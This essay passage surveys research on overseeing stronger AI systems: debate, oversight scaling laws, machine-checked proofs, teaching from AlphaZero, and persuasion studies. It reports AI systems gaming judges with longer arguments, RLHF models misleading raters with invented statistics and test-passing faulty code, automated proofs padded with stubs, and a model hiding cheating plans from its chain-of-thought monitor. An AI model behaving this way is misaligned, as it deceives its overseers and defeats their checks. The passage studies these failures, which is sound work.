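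The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critics to 150 words, and they acknowledge that this sometimes stopped a critic from explaining itself properly. They think training by debate will usually teach debaters to fool the judge unless it includes restrictions like this one.

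### When the overseer falls further behind

The judges in these experiments were only moderately weaker than the systems they judged. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points out of eleven. They took the ratings for the models' general ability from a website where people vote on which of two answers is better.

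They then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Shorter steps make each check easier but require more checks, all of which must succeed. If each of five checks succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all five will succeed only 59 per cent of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer and the chain has the number of steps that makes success most likely.

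| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7 per cent is far higher than the others, but barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking sides at random. The estimates fall further as the capability gap widens. However, more capable debaters in these games were hardly better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges were more accurate. If this pattern continued, improving the judge would help even if the debaters were improving too.

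Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from lines they fitted to the results of single games, not from observations of anyone overseeing a superintelligence. The models in those games acted deceptively only because they were instructed to. The programs in Backdoor Code were also simpler than real ones, and people could often see the malicious parts at a glance. The study is better evidence that oversight can get harder as the gap grows than it is for any particular figure.

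### The debt formula

Each of these methods ends in something the judge can check alone, such as a multiplication, a coin toss or the version of a software library. Irving and colleagues remark that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The yogurt's debt formula is hard to judge because the most important facts haven't happened yet.

Part of its promise could have come with a certificate. If a government owes $10 trillion at 3 per cent interest, paying off $1.18 trillion at the end of every year will clear the debt within ten years, and anyone with a spreadsheet can confirm this. It is harder to check that the formula will produce that much money without tax increases, because this depends on how millions of people and companies respond to it. No short certificate is known for such a claim.

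Suppose the government had set up a debate between two yogurts, one arguing that the formula would work and the other that frightened households would stop spending. They could have narrowed the dispute to how much households would save in the third year. An economist could then have looked up what households did after earlier reforms, but not what they would do under an untried formula. The debate would still have been useful, because the economists would have known which assumption to worry about before they changed anything.

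The yogurt's warning is also a bad sign. If any deviation from the formula brings ruin, the case for the formula probably depends on many claims about the economy all being exactly right. Prover-estimator debate would reject such an argument even if it were correct.

The government would also have had to check the specification, the exact statement of what the formula should achieve. A government could meet a clear-sounding specification such as "wipe out the national debt within a decade without tax increases" by printing money until its bonds and everyone's savings were worthless. A certificate or a formal proof in a language such as Lean, where a small program checks every step, would show only that the formula met the specification. Somebody would still have to read the specification and notice that it didn't mention savings.

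Debate also needs a second debater who wants to win. There is only one yogurt in Scalzi's story, and two vats of the same culture might prefer to cooperate. The government did have critics in its Nobel laureates, but it seems to have accepted their opinion without checking it, like the judges that did badly in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. It could have picked one change the economists wanted, asked the yogurt what would go wrong, and then asked the economists to find a mistake in the reply.

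## Machine-made proofs that no one can read

If every step of a theorem's proof is valid, the theorem is true regardless of what anybody does. So mathematics is where people have the best chance of judging a claim whose reasoning they can't follow. In 2026 mathematicians had to try to judge such claims about four famous problems.

### What the computer checks

A formal proof has to include every step, even those that mathematicians skip in an ordinary paper because they expect readers to fill them in. Mathematicians usually write formal proofs in Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct. To prove a theorem in Lean, people first need definitions of the things it is about. Then they state the theorem and write code that proves it. Lean expands the code into a complete chain of small logical steps, and a short program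 called the kernel checks each one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that this takes the argument down to the axioms of mathematics.

Take the statement that 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose we define the whole numbers as 0, the number after 0, the number after that, and so on, and write S(n) for the number after n. Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). The proof then goes like this:

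1. Since 2 is S(1), the second rule turns 2 + 2 into S(2 + 1).
2. Since 1 is S(0), the same rule turns 2 + 1 into S(2 + 0).
3. The first rule turns 2 + 0 into 2.
4. So 2 + 2 is S(S(2)), the number two places after 2, which is 4.

A program can check each line by comparing symbols. But if somebody had mistyped the second rule as n + S(m) = n + m, then 2 + 2 would equal 2 + 1, which would equal 2 + 0, which is 2. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 2, because the plus sign would no longer mean addition. Some of Lean's real definitions can also surprise a newcomer. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean, because the answer has to be a natural number too.

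People therefore still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets an author write "sorry" as a placeholder for a proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces the language with a theorem that 2 = 2, whose entire proof is "sorry". An author could "prove" that 2 = 3 in the same way, or by adding an axiom that implies it. Both tricks are easy to catch, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and "sorry" shows up in the list.

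A stub, which is a definition with the right name but little or no content, is harder to catch because the list of axioms doesn't reveal it. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced on a forum for Lean users that he had formalized a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis without "sorry". The hypothesis is about the zeta function, and five minutes later another user quoted a comment from the code that described its version of that function as a stub.

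The kernel could also have a bug. De Moura (2026) stresses in *Lean* that the kernel is small and that people can export proofs and check them independently. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. This is reassuring if errors are accidents. But a commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the known bugs matter only in examples designed to exploit them, and another wouldn't rule out a swarm of AI agents designing such examples. A superintelligence would be very good at finding these exploits, so people would need checkers that work even when the prover is trying to fool them.

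### A disproof that people rewrote

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid of the right scale does somewhat better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below n raised to that power once n was large enough. On 20 May 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

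Nine mathematicians had checked the proof and published their own version the same day. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model had extended Erdős's idea. We can treat the points of a square grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of richer number systems, in which far more numbers have size exactly 1. Adding such a number to a point moves it one unit, often onto another point of the arrangement, so having more of these numbers produces more pairs of points one unit apart.

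The mathematicians also simplified the argument. The model's version relied on a large collection of prime numbers with a special property, and one of the nine, Will Sawin, noticed that a single such prime was enough. They couldn't explain why the model had built up its number systems in steps of degree three, when steps of degree two would have been a little simpler. Its chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, only mentions possible "nuisances" with degree two. The mathematicians could still see that the construction worked without knowing the reason for this choice.

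Their version guarantees an exponent that exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). He could hardly have done this without knowing where the original argument was wasteful.

Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, asks whether any AI-generated proof has taught people something new about the problem. His answer here is "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful geometric tools. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him, and the next would be to generalize Erdős's grid.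 He guesses that the whole series would be fairly short. If he is right, experts could learn the disproof in days, even though nobody had found it in eighty years.

It was harder to formalize, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacked some of the number theory. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes an automated attempt that filled the gap with placeholder structures that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Another system, Aleph Prover, completed a version of about 33,000 lines by assuming two deep theorems from earlier work. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a version in 14,831 lines that assumes the same two theorems and contains no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. The researchers compared the two theorems with the published sources by hand.

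These two versions prove only that Erdős was wrong if the two assumed theorems are true. Few mathematicians would object, since both theorems are about sixty years old and well established. But someone who heard only that Lean had verified the disproof would not know that it depends on these theorems.

### Navier–Stokes and a paper that didn't match its code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that obeys them and starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims that such a fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. About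 10,000 AI agents worked on the winning attempt and produced a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

The theorem is about a fluid at rest that a smooth outside force sets in motion. This counts as a solution under the official description of the problem, but the theorem doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down when no force acts on it. It also doesn't predict what water will do, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so even a correct proof gives engineers no reason to change the design of a wing.

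Mathematicians believed the theorem before they could explain it, largely because the Lean code compiled, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The written proof is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Computational Complexity describes Lean's new role as a time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before writing it up in a form anyone can learn from.

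Experts knew roughly how the proof worked, but they didn't understand the step that no one had managed before. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth. OpenAI's agents seem to have solved that step by finding a way to make the force smooth, as did a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, for a simpler set of equations.

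They could try to learn that step from the paper and rely on the Lean code to confirm that the paper was right. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the code can't confirm this. One of its examples is a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression is 1 but this product is −1. A user asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to write the same argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. The Lean proof was valid, but the original proof was still wrong.

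Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. One step of the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives (its rate of change, the rate at which that changes, and so on) by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean code uses m + 5, so it assumes more and proves a weaker result than the paper claims. At another step, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

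The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it's a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn why, because the text they are studying isn't quite the argument that the computer checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, since resolving all the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem. But people can still compare a single lemma with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker meant to make such comparisons easier by matching the steps of a detailed written proof with parts of the code.

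On 26 October OpenAI claimed a result on another Millennium problem. It said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the forces between particles, "exists" in the mathematical sense. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Outsiders couldn't check the proof because OpenAI kept it private, not because of its length or difficulty.

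### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that these other points all have real part ½, which would put them on a single straight line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no written proof.

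A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 47,000 hours to read the code, or about 24 years of full-time work. The shorter version of the unit distance proof would take 41 hours. The new proof is unsurveyable, at least in this form, but its length may be due more to how Claude writes code than to the argument. The two versions of the unit distance proof rest on the same two assumptions, yet one is more than twice as long as the other.

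Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the length of the human one its de Bruijn factor. A commenter on Computational Complexity mentions examples with a factor of around 1,000. If that applied here, the argument would fill 17,000 lines of ordinary writing, or about 425 pages at 40 lines a page. With a factor of 10, it would fill 42,500 pages. (Newspapers reported that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later apologized for that figure, which was a joke.)

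People who develop and use Lean certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
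- Several proof checkers, some of them by outside programmers, accepted the proof. They worked from an inert export, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

The communities also say that two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. This removes much of the worry about a prover that looks for bugs in the checkers, though people still have to trust the programs that checked those formal proofs.

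Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement in Mathlib more than a year earlier. A person can read it in a minute. The statement is that for every complex number s except 1, if the zeta function is zero at s and s isn't a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. (1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one.) A careful reader would also study Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and the definitions it depends on, which might take weeks rather than 24 years.

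Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so none of them relies on "sorry". These theorems include a more general form of the hypothesis. The communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), that kernel was still rechecking the full export on 22 November. It had already accepted the files one by one, and other checkers had accepted the full export, so the announcement was probably only slightly premature.

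By December the Clay Institute still hadn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, as International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Maynard noted that no human, including Alpöge, yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge had started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a footnote in which Alpöge warned that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense" and said the Lean code should settle any doubt. He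 intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explanation.

### Whether an unread proof is knowledge

Philosophers had a similar argument about the Four Colour Theorem. In their 1976 proof, Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that a map containing any of these arrangements can't be the smallest, because a four-colouring of a smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map. So no map needs five colours. The computer ran for about 1,200 hours, and nobody could check all of its work by hand.

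The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem were changing what they meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof and see that the theorem had to be true. Now she also needed evidence that a machine was reliable, much as a physicist does. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, who starts to write that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself. His colleagues can't always reconstruct these proofs, but they admire him enough to accept the results anyway, with the note "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, but differed in that we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

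Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that it is a proof whether or not they can survey it. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but did not change the idea of proof.

Claude resembles Simon in some ways, but mathematicians accepted the Riemann Hypothesis because much simpler programs, which work by rules that people understand, had checked every step. Nobody had to take Claude's word for it. As with any certificate, the prover's aims wouldn't matter, even if it were a superintelligence, as long as it couldn't get a false proof past the checkers or choose the statement to be proved.

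The economist Campante asks whether a theorem has really been proved if no human can understand the proof. He grants that it is sometimes enough to know that something works, though people then need experts to test it. Maynard said mathematicians had never wanted only an answer to the Navier–Stokes question, but also the understanding behind it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University is more comfortable relying on the computer. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he doesn't understand the Riemann proof yet, but that the computer is "way pickier than I am", so a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him too.

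It seems fair to say that people now know that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and on better grounds than they have for many theorems that a couple of referees approved. Human readers, after all, accepted Kempe's faulty proof for eleven years. Mathematicians can also use the result straight away, since they have already proved many theorems that assume it.

Even before AI systems wrote proofs, people could check a proof without fully understanding it. The German mathematician Peter Scholze once had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems. According to slides published by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it.

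But nobody yet understands why the Riemann Hypothesis is true the way the nine mathematicians understand why Erdős was wrong. Sawin could see which parts of the unit distance proof to change and how much that would improve the result. Someone who has only the 17 million lines can't tell which of them contain the new idea, or whether it would work on another problem. Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (2000) imagines a future in which human scientists mostly interpret the discoveries of far more intelligent "metahumans".

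Park gives a practical reason to keep training people who can do such work, even if machines find all the proofs. He argues that formal checking depends on somebody knowing what the definitions and statements mean. If mathematicians stopped learning number theory, a computer could still confirm that a new proof matched its statement, but eventually nobody could tell whether the statement was the one they had meant to prove.

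## Explanations that teach and explanations that only persuade

A mathematician stuck on a step of the Riemann proof could ask Claude why the step holds. She would have a fluent answer within a minute, and she might feel that she understood. If she can't check the full account, she needs another way to find out whether she really understands the step.

### Where babies come from

Adults are in the superintelligence's position when they explain things to children. Yampolskiy lists some answers to a child who asks where babies come from. A five-year-old may hear that a seed from the daddy and an egg from the mommy join together in the mom's tummy. A younger child may hear that a stork brings babies, or that they come from a baby store. An adult can also talk about DNA and fertilization until the child thinks she has an answer, although she understood none of it. Yampolskiy expects a similar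 gap, perhaps a larger one, between a superintelligence and adult humans.

The answer about the seed and the egg leaves out nearly everything, but it is roughly true, and the child can use it to work out that a baby has two parents and may take after either of them. She may also worry about swallowing apple pips, because nobody told her where the simplification stops working.

Telling a child that the stork brings babies only satisfies her. It ends her questions, but whatever she works out from it will probably be wrong. A lecture on DNA is no better, even if every word is true, because she can't work out anything from it.

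The same lecture might teach a medical student. Once she knows that each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene, and that a child gets cystic fibrosis only by inheriting two faulty copies, she can calculate that two healthy carriers have a one in four chance of having an affected child. She can also do this for a disease the lecturer never mentioned, if it is inherited the same way.

One test of an explanation is whether the listener can then solve new cases unaided. The cases must be new because she could have memorized the old ones, and she must work unaided because the explainer might otherwise solve them for her. A simplified explanation will help her solve some cases but not others, and one that is only satisfying will leave her no better at solving them than before.

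Asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them, because they can feel that they understand something until they have to use what they know. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out, step by step, how the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower.

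A listener who passes the test has learned something, but not necessarily how the system reached its own answer. A child could learn long division from a calculator that uses a different method itself. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, since the listener may only need another month to learn. The test also requires someone who knows the right answers to the new cases.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

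The best evidence that a superior system can teach experts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles.

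AlphaZero can't describe its ideas in words, so the researchers had to extract them from its internal activity:

1. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. For each position it considers, its network produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it chose with those along continuations it rejected.
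2. They looked for a vector *v*, a list of weights for the activations, that gave the chosen continuation at least as high a score at every step: *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same step of the chosen and the rejected continuation. They favoured vectors that used few activations, and treated each vector as a candidate concept. (For concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality.)
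3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions, and the researchers tested it on others.
4. They rejected concepts that they could reconstruct as well from grandmasters' games as from AlphaZero's.

Suppose that in step 2 there are only three activations, which are 5, 2 and 7 on the chosen continuation and 5, 6 and 3 on the rejected one. A vector that reads only the third number gives scores of 7 and 3, so the third number may represent something AlphaZero was aiming for. The difference could also be a coincidence, so the researchers compared many steps and several rejected continuations.

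Fewer than 2% of candidates survived steps 3 and 4. Many of the others probably represented ideas people already had, or fitted only one position.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no written explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

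| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | New puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. Black's pawn move looked harmless but weakened the king's defences. Several moves later, that weakness made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses, but they rarely do it to prepare a queen sacrifice whose benefit comes only much later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it, and two of the four new ones afterwards.

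The grandmasters did this without anything like the fully accurate explanation that Yampolskiy's impossibility argument requires. They never saw the network's weights, and Schut and colleagues doubt that even their verbal descriptions capture the concepts, since any description has to use words for ideas people already have. The grandmasters seem to have learned from examples, as a child learns what counts as a dog. This makes it more likely that people could learn some of a superintelligence's concepts, even if nobody could define them in existing terms. But the method selected concepts that another network could learn, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Part of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculation, which people can't learn from lessons.

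The results from Schut and colleagues call for caution because the study had only four participants and no comparison group, and the researchers themselves call it a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, although puzzles were assigned to the two rounds at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange solutions. The researchers checked for something similar in their experiments with student networks. They trained some of the networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those networks improved much less. They had too few grandmasters to make the same comparison with people.

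Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. A cruder test, which counts only rises and falls, gives weaker evidence. The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, worse on 2 and the same on 3. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about one time in 18. The grandmasters probably learned something, but how much is uncertain.

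AlphaZero's moves make a good answer key because it wins its games. If the yogurt in Scalzi's story had taught the economists and marked their exercises, they could have scored full marks by learning to predict its answers, even if those answers were wrong. To test whether they had learned any economics, they would have needed exercises with answers from another source, such as records of what happened to prices in a country after a past reform.

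### Training that rewards approval

Developers reward language models for convincing people, usually without meaning to, whereas nobody rewarded AlphaZero for this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. The raters intend to reward correct answers but can reward only answers that look correct to them.

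Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far persuading people can diverge from teaching them. Their models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion weights each. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote computer programs. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers. These judges could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. The researchers also hired 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

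Training led the raters to approve more answers, but hardly increased the share of answers that were correct. For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards. When the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. When it was based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, the share rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. A rater who tossed a coin would have accepted only half of the wrong answers, so the arguments made people judge these answers less accurately than if they had guessed. For programs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent.

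The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than before, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot. It also invented more convincing evidence. One rater agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing and cited the model's made-up statistics as the reason. The model's programs became more tangled, so the students gave up on reading them and relied on tests. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. Before training, the model had written a tidier program for the same problem, which passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

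The result for programs is less surprising than the one for questions, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and it learned to pass simple tests. They chose easy tests because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple ones. Readers also had only three minutes for passages of several thousand words, and might have caught many more of the errors if they'd had a whole afternoon.

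Wen and colleagues never told the models to mislead anyone, and nothing in the study suggests the models intended to. Training reinforced whatever won approval. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

Such errors may also be harder to detect because they don't come from a deliberate plan. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. A system can produce a persuasive falsehood without any internal sign of lying, so evidence of good intentions doesn't remove this danger.

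### Losing an argument to a machine

Yampolskiy also expects that an advanced system could tailor believable lies to a particular listener's limits. He is surprised that anyone proposes letting AI systems aim competing explanations at human judges, as debate does. Nobody can yet test how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but researchers have compared current systems with the best human persuaders they could find.

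*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of a control group, who chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

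The AI systems moved participants by about 13 points more than the control chat did. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, the best performers in the researchers' 1,154-person tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

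Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI system, saw which of their conversations had changed people's minds, and looked up what the system would have written in their place. Afterwards, their conversations contained about 50% more checkable claims but were only one point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

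Slowing the system down worked better. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI system averaged 294 words and began replying in less than a second. When the researchers held it to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that much of the advantage came from the amount of information it could put in front of people. A limit on length and speed is also easy to impose, and judges don't have to understand the subject to insist on one. (A system held to human length and speed was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, so the limit didn't make it harmless.)

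The AI system's influence went beyond questionnaire ratings. In another of the experiments, it persuaded people to give their own money to the charity Save the Children, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

Some participants may have been persuaded because they learned something true. The experiment can't show whether people ended up with better-informed views, because it mainly measured changes of opinion, and there is no answer key for opinions on policy. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), gives some reason for concern, because it found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

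A listener could learn more by hearing the system argue for the other side as well. If it persuaded people equally well of either side, being persuaded by it would give her no reason to think that the policy was good. She could also apply the test for explanations, for example by trying to predict, after a conversation about rent control, what happened in a city that the system hadn't mentioned. If she predicted no better than before, she had learned very little from the 294-word replies, even if she had formed an opinion.

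### What a chain of thought reveals

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers check it for signs that the model is cheating. The text may not be an accurate record of the model's reasons. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note that suggests one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the note very probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the note. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used a less obvious cue, a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons, but almost never mentioned the pattern.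 In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints for newer models that reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 per cent of the time.

These tests may make chains of thought look less informative than they are, because a model can use a hint without writing out any steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that it is much harder for a model to keep its reasoning out of the text when a task is too difficult to do without writing down intermediate steps. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of a long calculation than of a simple preference. But some of the things people most want to know about a system's aim are simple. For example, a lender's network can mark an applicant down for her postcode without writing out any reasoning.

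Penalizing a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can make that text less useful. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to. When they also penalized it for writing this, it learned to write a chain of thought that would win approval. It stopped mentioning its plans but often kept cheating.

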